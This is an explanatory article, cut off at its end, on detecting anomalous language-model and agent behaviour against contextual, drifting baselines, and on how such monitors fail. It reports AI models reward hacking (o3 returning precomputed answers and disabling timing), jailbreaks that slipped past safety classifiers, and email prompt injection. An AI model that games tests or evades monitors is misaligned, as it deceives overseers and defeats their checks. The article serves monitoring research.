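# Detecting unusual model behaviour against a local baseline that shifts over time

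## Why one threshold for every case fails

Anomaly detection means finding cases that do not fit an expected pattern. Banks use it to catch stolen credit cards, and network operators use it to find intruders. Operators of AI systems can use the same methods to watch language models, which generate text in response to a prompt, and agents. Agents are language models that act by calling tools, for example to run a command, search a mailbox or edit a file. A monitor reads these outputs and actions as they arrive and picks out the few that deserve a closer look.

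The simplest monitor applies the same limit to every case. This works well enough when the cases are similar, but in a deployed AI system they mostly aren't, and a limit that suits one kind of work can be useless for another.

### The parts of a detector

A detector computes an anomaly score for each case, which can be an output, an action or a whole session. The less the case resembles normal ones, the higher the score. The detector also needs a baseline, which is the distribution of scores among normal cases, and a threshold. It raises an alarm when a score exceeds the threshold.

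Suppose normal sessions average about 4 tool calls, with a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of 1. We could score each session by its distance from 4 in standard deviations and set the threshold at 3. If the counts follow a bell curve, about one normal session in 370 will raise an alarm.

Some detectors output only a label, "normal" or "anomalous", without showing the score. Chandola, Banerjee and Kumar (2009), in their survey *Anomaly Detection*, point out that scores let the analyst adjust the threshold to suit the domain, or ignore it and read the cases from the highest score down. But if the baseline is wrong, the cases are ranked in the wrong order, and moving the threshold can't correct this because it only changes how many cases raise an alarm.

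### Three kinds of anomaly

Chandola and colleagues divided anomalies into point, contextual and collective types, and later work such as *Challenges in anomaly and change point detection* (2022) and *MSAD* (2025) uses the same three types.

A point anomaly is unusual compared with all the data. METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, gives an example in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). It asked OpenAI's model o3 to write a fast kernel, a small program for a graphics processor. Instead, o3 wrote code that found the answer the scoring system had already computed, returned it, and switched off the synchronisation that the timer relied on, so the kernel appeared to run almost infinitely fast. No legitimate kernel runs that fast on any task, so a monitor could flag the run time without any context.

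A contextual anomaly is unusual only in its setting. Chandola and colleagues separate the attributes that fix the context, such as the date, from those that describe behaviour, such as the amount spent. In their example, a shopper normally spends $100 a week but $1,000 in Christmas week, so spending $1,000 in a week of July is anomalous. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a server misconfiguration that occasionally caused its language model, Claude, to give high probability to characters that should rarely appear. Some people who asked a question in English found a Thai greeting in the middle of the answer. The same greeting would be ordinary in a reply to a Thai prompt, so a monitor that counted Thai characters across all traffic would be unlikely to flag either one.

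A collective anomaly is a group of cases that is unusual as a group, although each case may be ordinary. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models began mentioning goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. One "little goblin" in an answer is unremarkable, but use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, and the habit became more noticeable in later models. Checking answers one at a time would not have found this, because no single answer was unusual.

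Most methods look for point anomalies, which *Challenges in anomaly and change point detection* connects with the classical assumption that observations are independent. An agent's actions are not independent, because each tool call depends on what the last one returned. Chandola and colleagues give an example from computer security in which a buffer overflow (a common way to break into a program) is followed by a remote login and then a file transfer. Each event also appears elsewhere in the log without being part of an attack, but in that order they look like a break-in followed by data theft.

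A point or collective anomaly can also be a contextual anomaly once the analyst takes context into account, but using a single threshold for every case leaves context out.

### A mail agent among coding agents

In an invented example, a company runs equal numbers of coding agents and mail agents. Coding agents average 40 tool calls a session, with a standard deviation of 10, while mail agents average 4, with a standard deviation of 1. One day, a mail agent makes 12 calls in a single session.

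This session is (12 − 4) / 1 = 8 standard deviations above the mean for mail agents. If we pool all the sessions, the mean is 22. The pooled variance is the average variance within the groups, (10² + 1²) / 2 = 50.5, plus the variance between the group means, 18² = 324, because each group mean lies 18 calls from 22. The total is 374.5, and its square root, the pooled standard deviation, is about 19. The session with 12 calls is therefore about half a standard deviation below the pooled mean, so its call count looks slightly low.

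Moving the threshold doesn't help. If it is set two standard deviations above the pooled mean, at about 61 calls, about 2% of normal coding sessions will raise an alarm (again assuming bell curves), while a mail agent would have to exceed its own group's mean by 57 standard deviations to raise one. A threshold of 7 calls would suit the mail agents, but nearly every coding session would raise an alarm.

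A detector that learned the two-humped shape of the pooled data would do slightly better, because 12 calls falls in the valley between the humps. It would treat the session like a very short coding session, and about one coding session in 400 is that short. But it would miss a mail session with 40 calls. That count is 36 standard deviations from the mail group's mean, yet it falls exactly at the peak of the coding hump.

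Wilkinghoff, Madan and colleagues (2026), in *Out of Context*, a position paper mainly about detectors that combine several kinds of sensor data, put the general point in terms of probability. Write x for the observation and c for its context. The pooled baseline is

p(x) = Σ p(x | c) · p(c),

the sum over all contexts of how likely x is in that context, weighted by how common the context is. An analyst usually wants to know whether x is improbable under p(x | c), for the context that the case actually came from. The pooled p(x) cannot settle this, because many different sets of contexts add up to the same pool. Nor does it help to compare a case with every context and accept the best fit, since the mail agent with 40 calls then passes as a coding agent. The monitor has to know or infer the context first. (How to divide cases into contexts is a hard question of its own.)

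Real traffic is less balanced than the example. About half of the tool calls on Anthropic's public API come from software engineering, while customer service, sales, finance and e-commerce account for a few percentage points each, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic claims half of its AI agent tool calls are to do with software engineering*. A pooled baseline for such traffic would reflect programming more than anything else, but it would also be used to judge behaviour in the smaller fields.

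### Counting a detector's errors

To compare detectors, analysts count their mistakes. In another invented example, a monitor checks 1,000 sessions, of which 20 are truly anomalous.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anomalous | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Normal | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

- The false-alarm rate is the share of normal cases that the monitor flags: 49 / 980 = 5%. Many authors call it the false-positive rate.
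- Sensitivity is the share of anomalous cases that the monitor flags: 16 / 20 = 80%. It also goes by the names of true-positive rate, recall and detection probability.
- Prevalence is the share of all cases that are anomalous: 20 / 1,000 = 2%.
- Precision is the share of alarms that are true: 16 / 65, or about 25%. It depends on prevalence, so the same detector has lower precision where anomalies are rarer.

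All of these figures except prevalence were calculated at one threshold. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarises performance across all thresholds. It is the probability that a random anomalous case scores higher than a random normal one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. The table contains 20 × 980 = 19,600 such pairs. In 16 × 931 = 14,896 of them, the monitor ranked the pair correctly, flagging the anomalous case and passing the normal one. In 4 × 49 = 196 it did the reverse. In the other 4,508 pairs, both cases fell on the same side of the threshold, so their order can't be determined without the scores. The AUROC could therefore be anywhere between 0.76 and 0.99, a range wide enough to be a reason to ask for the scores.

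An AUROC that mixes contexts can also mislead because, as Wilkinghoff and colleagues note, it relies on one ranking being right for all of them. In the earlier example of two groups of agents, if the score is the raw number of tool calls and every anomalous session is a mail agent making 12 calls, each anomaly outranks practically every normal mail session but almost no normal coding session. Each therefore outranks about half of the normal sessions, and the AUROC is 0.50, the same as chance. If the score is instead each session's distance from its own group's mean, the AUROC is nearly 1.

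### Why normal does not stay the same

So far we have assumed that we need to estimate the baseline only once. This is safe if the scores are stationary, meaning that their statistical properties do not change over time. Drift is a change over time in the distribution of the monitored scores, whatever its cause.

Operators have good reason to expect a deployed language model to drift. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) describes such a model as a process in which each interaction (a prompt, a response, and feedback from users or tools) can influence the next prompt. The distribution of responses may also change when operators replace the model, the retrieval system that supplies it with documents, or other parts. Xie's monitor computes a statistic from all the scores so far and raises an alarm the first time the statistic exceeds a threshold b. The operator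 chooses b to limit false alarms under a reference regime. When that regime ends, the guaranteed false-alarm rate no longer applies, and Xie says the operator may have to suspend the old guarantees and rebuild them.

In early 2026 Anthropic reported that the time its coding agent, Claude Code, worked before stopping in its longest sessions had nearly doubled in three months, from under 25 minutes to over 45. A time limit fitted to the longest sessions at the start of that period would have been much too short by the end. The increase was smooth across model releases, so an operator who re-estimated the baseline only when a new model came out would have missed much of the change.

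Behaviour can also change without a new model. One fault in Anthropic's postmortem sent some requests to the wrong servers. It affected 0.8% of requests to one model at first, and then a routine change in how the company distributed traffic raised this to 16% in the worst hour. Anthropic found the earliest complaints hard to tell from ordinary variation in user feedback. This difficulty seems to be general, because detecting unusual behaviour requires knowing the size of ordinary variation, which keeps changing. What counts as normal for a deployed model depends on the period, the version and the set of users.

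### Unusual and unsafe are different things

An anomaly score measures how unusual a case is, but whether the case is unsafe depends on what the act does or could do. Computer security has long linked the two. CERIAS, a security research centre at Purdue University, traces the classic model of anomaly detection to Denning's 1987 work, which assumed that exploiting a system's vulnerabilities involves abnormal use of the system. This assumption is reasonable for an intruder, who wants different things from the system's normal users, but less reliable for an agent, which may do something harmful in the course of its usual work. *TraceAegis* (2025), which checks the inputs, outputs and order of an agent's tool calls, still makes the assumption when it sets out to decide whether a sequence is "benign or abnormal", as if these were opposites.

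METR's results show that behaviour a monitor should report isn't always unusual. METR was looking for reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the test instead of doing the task. Across one large suite of tasks, o3 did this in 0.7% of runs, though METR may have missed some. In a suite of AI research tasks, METR counted 39 cases in 128 runs, including 21 in 21 runs of one task. METR judged the cheating itself fairly benign, but a monitor should still report it. On the task where o3 cheated in every run, a monitor that used o3's own runs as its baseline would have treated cheating as normal and flagged an honest solution.

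This result is a problem for local baselines. Comparing the mail agent with similar agents exposed its unusual behaviour, but comparing o3's runs with other runs of the same task would hide the cheating, because it looks rare only against a wider pool of runs.

ChatGPT's mentions of goblins are the opposite case, because they were rare and harmless. They clustered in its optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, so goblins came up almost 80 times as often per response there as elsewhere. A monitor that took personality into account would be right to flag a goblin in a conversation that didn't use "Nerdy", but the flag wouldn't make anyone safer. It might still be useful, since OpenAI eventually traced the habit to a training reward that favoured creature metaphors.

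### Learning only from normal cases

Many detectors learn from normal cases alone because, as Chandola and colleagues explain, labelled anomalies are expensive to collect and seldom cover every type, and new types keep appearing. Such a detector needs no list of possible attacks, which helps when nobody knows what a new model will do.

It does need a calibration set. This is a collection of cases believed to be normal, used to estimate the baseline and set the threshold, and both can be wrong if that belief is wrong. If nobody has reviewed the cases, the operator is assuming that bad ones are too few to matter. That assumption can fail badly. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected cheating at a higher rate than in any public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. Discarding the runs with cheating left no data for several informative long tasks, so an operator could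 not have built a clean baseline for those tasks from the remaining runs.

Even a clean calibration set cannot represent kinds of work it does not contain, so the first mail agent in a company of coding agents will look unusual however well it behaves. And an attacker who knows what normal behaviour looks like can imitate it, as Chandola and colleagues warned. The monitor measures only how closely a case resembles the calibration cases, so a rule or a reviewer must separately check whether the act itself was harmful. Some of those checks have to cover cases that raised no alarm, because common harms will be among them.

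## Choosing what each case is compared with

A mail agent that makes 12 tool calls in a session looks unusual compared with other mail agents but ordinary compared with coding agents. So before computing any score, an operator has to decide which cases to use for comparison, and each choice can hide some faults. The operator can use the same agent's recent sessions, the past sessions most similar in content, the sessions of its peers (other agents doing the same task), or the behaviour that usually follows the same kind of request.

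### The agent's own past, and its peers

The recent past is the easiest context to collect, because the monitor has already processed it. It suits a system that does a lot of similar work and changes slowly, since a sudden jump then stands out. The most recent day isn't always the best comparison, though. If an agent sends reports every Monday, the previous Monday is a better guide to this Monday than Sunday is. A more serious problem is that the past may already contain the fault. If an agent began copying customers' addresses to an outside server two weeks ago, comparing today with last week won't reveal it.

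Comparing an agent with its peers helps when something changes for all of them. Suppose the mail server slows down, every mail agent has to retry its searches, and the average rises from 4 calls a session to 8. If the standard deviation is 1, each agent is now 4 standard deviations above its own past average, and a comparison with that past flags them all. None of them looks unusual when compared with the others.

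Comparing an agent with its peers can't expose a fault that they all share. For example, o3 cheated in every run of one task, so comparing those runs with each other would not reveal the cheating. An operator with enough data can compare an agent with both its peers and its own past. If its behaviour differs from its past but not from its peers, the cause is probably shared, such as a new model version, whereas an agent that differs from both probably has a problem of its own.

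### The nearest cases by content

Sometimes nobody has recorded which task each session belongs to. The operator can then compare each case with the past cases closest to it. This requires turning text into numbers, for instance with an embedding, which places texts of similar meaning near each other. (Some methods cluster the model's internal activations instead.)

The best-known method of this kind is the local outlier factor (LOF), which Breunig, Kriegel and colleagues (2000) designed for data whose groups differ in density. Their example has 400 cases in a sparse group, 100 in a dense group, and one case just outside the dense group. A rule that flags cases far from their neighbours can't catch that one case without also flagging the whole sparse group, because the cases in that group are also far from their neighbours.

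LOF instead compares how crowded a case's surroundings are with how crowded its neighbours' surroundings are. The analyst chooses one number, MinPts, which is the number of neighbours to use. The calculation for a case p then has four steps:

1. Find the MinPts nearest neighbours of p. The distance to the furthest of them is p's k-distance.
2. For each neighbour o, take the actual distance from p to o or o's own k-distance, whichever is larger. This is the reachability distance, and it keeps chance differences between very close cases from affecting the result much.
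3. Average the reachability distances and take the inverse. This is p's local density.
4. Divide the average local density of the neighbours by the local density of p. The result is p's LOF.

A value near 1 means that p's surroundings are about as crowded as its neighbours', while a value well above 1 means that p is isolated compared with its neighbours.

In an invented example, four sessions last 10, 11, 12 and 13 seconds, four last 100, 110, 120 and 130 seconds, and one lasts 18 seconds. With MinPts set to 2, the nearest neighbours of the 18-second session are the 13- and 12-second sessions, at distances of 5 and 6. Both distances exceed the neighbours' own k-distances of 2 and 1, so they are used unchanged, and they average 5.5. The local density is therefore 1 / 5.5 = 0.182. The same steps give each neighbour a density of 1 / 1.5 = 0.667, so the 18-second session's LOF is 0.667 / 0.182,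 or about 3.7.

| Session length (seconds) | Average reachability distance | Local density | LOF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 11, 12, 13 | 1.5 each | 0.667 | 1 |
| 18 | 5.5 | 0.182 | 3.7 |
| 100, 110, 120, 130 | 15 each | 0.067 | 1 |

Ranking by distance alone would put the 18-second session below all four long ones. LOF ranks it first, without any labels for the two kinds of work. Breunig and colleagues also proved that a case deep inside a group has an LOF between 1 / (1 + ε) and 1 + ε, where ε is small if the reachability distances within the group are nearly equal. One LOF threshold can therefore work for groups of very different density.

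The method fails when anomalies repeat. If we add sessions of 19 and 20 seconds to the example, the three odd sessions become one another's neighbours, and the highest LOF falls from 3.7 to 1.3. An attacker who tries the same trick many times produces this effect without extra effort. Setting MinPts above the number of similar anomalies brings ordinary sessions back into the comparison, but the operator doesn't know that number in advance. Exact copies also cause a problem, because a case with at least MinPts duplicates has infinite density. Breunig and colleagues suggest counting only neighbours at distinct positions, which seems wise for language models, since they often repeat a stock refusal word for word.

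### Separating context from behaviour

LOF treats all variables alike. If the distance is calculated from both mailbox size and number of tool calls, a session may look isolated only because the user has a very large mailbox, which the agent did not cause.

*Conditional Anomaly Detection* (Song, Wu, Jermaine and Ranka, 2007) divides the variables into "environmental" variables, x, which describe the context, and "indicator" variables, y, which describe the behaviour. Behaviour counts as an anomaly only if it is improbable in its context, so a rare context isn't an anomaly in itself.

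The analyst first decides which variables belong to x and which to y. An algorithm then fits a set of overlapping bell curves, U₁, U₂ and so on, to the contexts of past cases, and another set, V₁, V₂ and so on, to their behaviour. It also estimates p(Vⱼ | Uᵢ), which is how often behaviour of type j occurs in contexts of type i. For a new case, the detector computes

p(y | x) = Σᵢ p(Uᵢ | x) · Σⱼ p(Vⱼ | Uᵢ) · p(y | Vⱼ),

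and the lower this is, the more anomalous the case.

For example, let x be the length of the user's request and y the number of tool calls in the session. Suppose some sessions make only a few calls, while others belong to a "many calls" group with a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of 10. This group includes 2% of sessions that follow a short request and 90% of those that follow a long one. For a session with 40 calls, the density of the "many calls" group is about 0.04, and that of the other group is practically zero. So p(y | x) is 0.02 × 0.04 = 0.0008 after a short request and 0.9 × 0.04 = 0.036 after a long one, which is 45 times higher. If the request is of medium length and could equally well count as short or long, the detector averages the two values and gets 0.0184.

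The detector infers the context from x alone, because choosing whichever context best fits a case's behaviour could let an unusual case pass as normal. Wilkinghoff and colleagues note that choosing the worst-fitting context is no better, because it exaggerates harmless deviations. They also warn against training a detector to ignore differences between settings, as is common elsewhere in machine learning, because those differences may be needed to tell a change of context from a real fault. Using a single pooled reference also confuses the two.

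Some contexts are easier to observe than others. Wilkinghoff and colleagues distinguish external conditions, such as the time of day, from hidden factors that the detector must infer, and from evidence from a second channel, such as a motion sensor that can show a fast heartbeat is due to exercise. In their example of a person in a museum gallery at night, the monitor can easily check the time, but it must infer whether the person is a guard and may be wrong.

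Their argument is conceptual, but King, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured the effect in *Contextual Learning for Anomaly Detection in Tabular Data*. They ran the same kind of neural network on eight datasets, with and without treating one variable as context. The average AUROC was modestly higher with context, at 0.797 compared with 0.760, but results got worse on two of the datasets.

### Judging a reply given its request

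For a chatbot, the natural context is the user's request. Hong and Hauskrecht (2016), in *Detecting Unusual Input-Output Associations in Multivariate Conditional Data*, describe the general problem as finding unusual responses to a given input, where the input and the response may both have many dimensions. This comparison suits cases where the meaning of a reply depends on what the user asked.

Attackers have exploited monitors that lack this context. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes people who got a model to call chemical reagents "food flavorings", so that the reply looked harmless to a classifier that saw nothing else. The company's earlier safeguard against help with weapons had used one classifier for prompts and another for replies. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the pair with an "exchange classifier",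 which reads the reply together with its prompt while the model is still writing. They then measured how often each version refused a query in real traffic:

| System | Share of queries refused |
|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 0.038% |
| Small exchange classifier that passes suspicious cases to a larger one | 0.036% |
| Final system, which first screens the model's internal activations | 0.050% |

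The exchange classifier refused about half as many queries as the separate classifiers, even though Cunningham and colleagues had set both to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of conversations. It also seemed harder to beat. Paid attackers found 2 serious weaknesses in 226,000 queries, against 13 in 695,000 for the separate classifiers. But these counts are small, and a result this good would still occur about one time in five if the exchange classifier were no better. The exchange classifier also used 50% more compute. The final system used about a fortieth as much compute as the exchange classifier and refused slightly more queries.

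Some of these refusals were correct. Anthropic gives the 0.050% as a rate "on harmless queries", while the paper defines it as the share of all queries refused. The difference is probably small, since nearly all traffic is harmless. The choice of comparison matters more. Anthropic reports an 87% drop from the 0.38% of its first published system, but the drop is only about 32% from the 0.073% in the table.

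An overall false-alarm rate can also hide a much higher rate in one context. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) tested that first system on chemistry-related conversations from WildChat, where it blocked 3.4% of the queries that the model itself had not refused. This is about nine times the overall figure, although the two come from different traffic. Someone studying chemistry would have been blocked much more often than the average user, so an operator should count false alarms separately for each context.

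A pure anomaly detector, which scores how improbable a reply is given its prompt, would classify a nerve agent recipe as normal if the user had asked for one, because the request makes that reply likely. Anthropic's classifiers are protected from this mistake because they were trained on examples of harmful and harmless content.

### How narrow to make the context

Whichever kind of context the operator picks, they also have to decide how finely to divide it. For example, they could compare a mail agent with all mail agents, or only with those serving the same customer at the same hour.

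The case for narrow contexts comes from what statisticians call the law of total variance, which King and colleagues use to justify their method. If Y is the behaviour and C the context, then

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | C)] + Var(E[Y | C]).

These are the same within-group and between-group variances as in the earlier example of mail and coding agents, where they were 50.5 and 324. Comparing each agent with its own group removes the between-group variance of 324, so much smaller deviations can be detected.

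Further divisions usually remove less variance, and they quickly reduce the number of cases in each context. With 10 types of agent, 20 customers and 24 hours of the day, there are 4,800 contexts. A company with 48,000 recorded sessions would have an average of 10 per context, and many contexts would be empty. An average of 10 cases typically differs from the true mean by about a third of a standard deviation (σ / √10).

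Having few cases in a context affects thresholds more than averages. King and colleagues set each context's threshold at the highest score among its training cases. If normal cases are interchangeable, then after 10 cases the next one has a 1 in 11 chance of scoring higher than all of them and raising a false alarm. After 1,000 cases, the chance is about 1 in 1,000. How many cases a context needs depends on the false-alarm rate the operator will accept. King and colleagues use only one context variable at a time, partly to avoid sparse contexts.

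In *Conversational Context Classification*, Pan (2026) defined normal conversation as a single topic, such as machine learning, and fitted a detector to the internal states of two small language models using 20 examples. The detector separated the topics well at some layers, but the study was too narrow to establish much. The test set had only 10 normal cases, so a single false alarm would have moved the measured false-alarm rate by 10 percentage points. The task was also fairly easy, since it involved distinguishing, for example, a question about neural networks from a request for a margarita recipe.

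The same trade-off applies to LOF, where the width is MinPts, and to comparisons with the recent past, where the width is the length of the window.

One compromise is to combine a small context's average with that of a larger one. Suppose a new customer's mail agent has had 5 sessions averaging 7 calls, while mail agents in general average 4. We could give the general average the weight of 15 sessions, which makes the estimate (5 × 7 + 15 × 4) / 20 = 4.75. The customer's own sessions count for more as they accumulate. The right weight for the general average depends on how much customers' true averages vary. I suspect most operators should start with wide contexts and split them only where normal behaviour clearly differs.

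### A context that explains the anomaly away

More data doesn't help if the analyst chooses the wrong context variable. Suppose an attacker hides an instruction in an email, and the mail agent that reads it searches the entire mailbox. The agent makes 12 calls instead of the usual 4, and the session lasts six minutes instead of two. An analyst who uses session length as the context will compare this session with other six-minute sessions, in which 12 calls are normal. This comparison hides the anomaly because the session was long only because of the extra calls.

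The user's request would have been a better choice because the user wrote it before the agent opened the email, so the attack could not have changed it. Twelve calls are still 8 standard deviations above what is expected for a simple request. In general, it's safer to use variables that the monitored behaviour can't affect. Even a variable set before the session can be unreliable. For example, an earlier fault may have corrupted the agent's saved notes.

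Automatic selection may make this mistake more likely. King and colleagues briefly train the detector with each variable as the context, then keep the variable that gives the best predictions on held-out, mostly normal data. This procedure needs no labelled anomalies, but without them it can't test whether anomalies remain visible. Session length could do very well on such a test because it predicts the number of calls so closely.

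On a dataset of Spotify songs, the procedure chose loudness as the context, and the AUROC fell from 0.697 to 0.665. On a dataset of network intrusions, it chose whether the login was a guest login, and the AUROC fell from 0.674 to 0.639. Choosing the network service would have raised the AUROC to 0.872, but finding this out required labelled anomalies. Neither bad choice is obviously an effect of the anomalies, so a context must be able to worsen detection in other ways.

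### Asking a language model to judge the context

One way to try to avoid all these choices is to show a language model the whole record and ask whether anything looks wrong. *SmartBench* (Zou, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested this on records from real and simulated smart homes. Some anomalies were visible in a single snapshot, such as a heater and an air conditioner running together. Others depended on context, such as a humidifier that runs while the humidity keeps falling. For the second kind, the model received a sequence averaging about 400 events and a short description of the household.

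Their main measure was F1, which combines precision P and sensitivity R as 2PR / (P + R). Across ten models, it averaged 66.7% on the snapshots and 60.5% on the context-dependent cases. Half of the test cases were anomalous, so a monitor that flagged everything would have a precision of 50%, a sensitivity of 100% and an F1 of 66.7%. On the context-dependent cases, only two models beat that:

| Model | F1 | Sensitivity | False-alarm rate |
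|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.6% | 91.0% | 78.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | 66.8% | 79.8% | 59.2% |
| GPT-5 mini | 64.6% | 68.8% | 44.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 59.3% | 59.0% | 40.0% |
| GPT-5 | 57.1% | 48.8% | 22.2% |
| Flagging every case | 66.7% | 100% | 100% |

F1 is a poor guide here because models can score well on it by raising alarms freely. GPT-5 ranked eighth of the ten by F1, but it had the widest gap between sensitivity and false-alarm rate, so it was arguably the best at telling anomalous records from normal ones. But its false-alarm rate was still four times the 5.5% it had on the snapshots. In a home where 2% of the records were anomalous, only about 1 in 23 of its alarms would be true.

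Zou and colleagues suggest that the models did worse on the context-dependent cases because the records were longer. Length may be part of the reason, but cutting the number of tokens (the pieces of text a model reads) by more than half in 50 long records helped most models only slightly or not at all. Showing the models worked examples first seems to have helped more, with an average F1 of 71.2% on 50 context-dependent cases. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well do better.

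## Scoring a case from the model's internal activations

The scores so far use behaviour that anyone can observe from outside the model, such as the number of tool calls or the wording of a reply. An operator who runs the model can also read its activations, the numbers it computes while producing a reply. These may differ between two cases that look alike from outside, and some are available before the model has written anything. A detector that reads tool-call records works with any model, but a customer who reaches the model through an API can't use one that reads activations.

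### Activations

A language model represents each token of text as a long list of numbers. A series of layers each change the list a little, and the values after each layer are the model's activations. Llama 3 8B, for example, has 32 layers, and each produces 4,096 numbers per token. Monitors often use only the last token's activations, because by then the model has processed all the earlier text.

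Each case then becomes a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions, and the normal cases form a cloud of points. We would like unsafe cases to lie far from the cloud, but small random differences in thousands of irrelevant dimensions can easily add up to more than a real difference in a few dimensions that matter. A detector therefore needs a rule for how much weight to give each difference.

### Mahalanobis distance

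The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a case lies from the average in units of ordinary variation. Write x for the activations of the case, μ for the average over normal cases, and Σ for the covariance matrix, a table of how much each activation varies and how each pair varies together. The distance is

d(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)).

With one variable, the Mahalanobis distance is the number of standard deviations from the mean, as in the mail agents example. With several, it also accounts for the correlations between them. Suppose the number of tool calls in a session and the session's length have a correlation of 0.9. A session that is 2 standard deviations above average in both has a distance of 2.1, which is ordinary. A session that is 2 above in calls and 2 below in length has a distance of 8.9, although neither value is remarkable by itself. A "diagonal" Mahalanobis distance ignores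 the correlations and gives both sessions 2.8.

The covariance matrix Σ is hard to estimate. For 4,096 activations it has about 8.4 million distinct entries, far too many to estimate from a few hundred cases. To deal with this, analysts add a small constant to each variance, shrink the estimated correlations towards zero, or use the diagonal version.

The basic method also fits a single μ and Σ to all normal cases together, so it would miss the mail agent with 12 calls.

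### Sparse autoencoders

Another approach is to transform the activations before measuring any distance. Many researchers believe that language models represent concepts as directions in activation space, and that a model can represent more concepts than it has dimensions because these directions overlap slightly. If so, a single activation mixes many concepts.

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that tries to separate them. Its encoder turns the activations a into a longer list of features, z, of which most are zero. Its decoder then tries to rebuild a from z. Training minimises

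‖a − â‖² + λ · Σ |zⱼ|,

where â is the rebuilt version. The first term penalises errors in rebuilding, while the second penalises the use of features, so the network learns to describe each case with only a few. The constant λ sets the balance between the two.

### Distance to the nearest group of safe cases

Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, used sparse autoencoders to build a local baseline. Each autoencoder has 16,384 features, and a typical case from Llama 3 8B activates about 66 of them. They start from the idea that similar cases tend to activate the same few features, so a detector that compares a case with similar ones works with far fewer dimensions.

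Their simpler detector works as follows:

1. **Encode.** The model answers a large set of safe requests. The detector takes the activations at the last token of each answer, from one layer in the middle or later part of the model, and converts them into features.
2. **Cluster.** The k-means algorithm sorts the safe cases into between 50 and 200 clusters, depending on the model. Each cluster has a centre, which is the average of its members.
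3. **Mask.** The detector counts how often each feature is active across all the safe cases and keeps only the most frequent ones, between 25 and 400 of them.
4. **Score.** For a new case, the detector finds the nearest centre using all the features. It then adds up the absolute differences between the case and that centre, using only the features in the mask.

In an invented example with three features, the mail cluster has its centre at (4, 1, 0) and the coding cluster at (0, 6, 3). A new case at (9, 1, 2) is 5.4 from the mail centre and 10.3 from the coding centre, so it is compared with the mail centre. If the mask keeps only the first two features, the score is |9 − 4| + |1 − 1| = 5.

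A more elaborate version learns a separate mask for each cluster. Each mask keeps the features the autoencoder needs to rebuild the activations of that cluster's cases. For most models, the method also adjusts the autoencoder slightly for each cluster. A new case's score is the error in rebuilding its activations.

Chen and colleagues collected about 206,000 safe cases per model and held back a fifth of them for testing. The unsafe cases, about 314,000 per model, were requests for harmful content, toxic language, and attacks designed to get past a model's safety training. The results below are averages over these three kinds, with sensitivity measured at a false-alarm rate of 5%. The supervised probe is a simple classifier trained on labelled safe and unsafe cases.

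| Model | Frequency mask: AUROC | Sensitivity | Learned mask: AUROC | Sensitivity | Supervised probe: AUROC | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | 0.762 | 28.7% | 0.794 | 35.9% | 0.982 | 87.6% |
| Ministral 8B | 0.914 | 67.5% | 0.896 | 68.5% | 0.993 | 96.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.937 | 45.7% | 0.912 | 45.0% | 0.972 | 90.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.915 | 42.9% | 0.917 | 58.1% | 0.993 | 95.7% |
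| GPT-oss 20B | 0.900 | 53.5% | 0.919 | 71.9% | 0.990 | 94.8% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.856 | 26.4% | 0.904 | 64.2% | 0.983 | 94.2% |

On the five larger models, the detectors' AUROC is not much lower than the probe's, but their sensitivity is. At the same false-alarm rate, the frequency mask caught an average of 47% of unsafe cases on those models, while the probe caught 94%. If 2% of cases were unsafe, about one in six of the frequency mask's alarms would be for unsafe cases.

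The comparison is generous to the probe, which learned from labelled examples of unsafe behaviour and may do worse on new kinds of attack.

It is also a little generous to the detectors. They learned only from safe cases, but Chen and colleagues chose settings such as the number of clusters by AUROC, which requires labelled unsafe cases. The choice matters a lot for some models. Ministral's AUROC was 0.914 with 50 clusters, but 0.767 with 25 and 0.768 with 100. An operator with no unsafe cases could not have known to pick 50.

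Safe and unsafe cases in the same cluster mostly activated the same features, with a median overlap of at least 94% for every model. The strength of those activations therefore distinguished the unsafe cases from the safe ones.

Chen and colleagues also prove a bound on how often a detector fitted to a limited number of safe cases will disagree with one fitted to unlimited data when both are applied to new safe cases. The number of safe cases needed to find the right mask grows only with the logarithm of the number of features, which helps explain why 16,384 features aren't too many. The proof takes the autoencoder as given and leaves clustering errors as separate terms. It shows that the detector can learn what safe cases look like, but whether unsafe cases look different has to be tested by experiment.

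### Harmless work that the detector has never seen

The safe cases in that test included the harmless parts of the collections that supplied the unsafe cases. Chen and colleagues also tested how the detector handles kinds of work missing from its calibration set by adding about 54,000 harmless cases from two other sources, one of sentence-completion questions and one of ordinary requests for help.

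The frequency mask's AUROC fell to between 0.265 and 0.750, and was worse than chance on three of the six models.

Unfamiliar work may not be the only reason. The detector's sensitivity in this test was between 0% and 29.5%, well below the earlier figures, even though the threshold again allowed 5% false alarms on familiar safe cases. Adding unfamiliar harmless cases can't change the sensitivity. Some of the drop may come from pooling all the unsafe cases instead of averaging the three kinds. The false-alarm rate on the unfamiliar work, which was as high as 92%, is therefore clearer evidence than the AUROC.

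The proposed remedy is to calibrate the scores separately in each cluster. If s(x) is the original score of a case in cluster c, the new score is

g(x) = a_c · s(x) + b_c,

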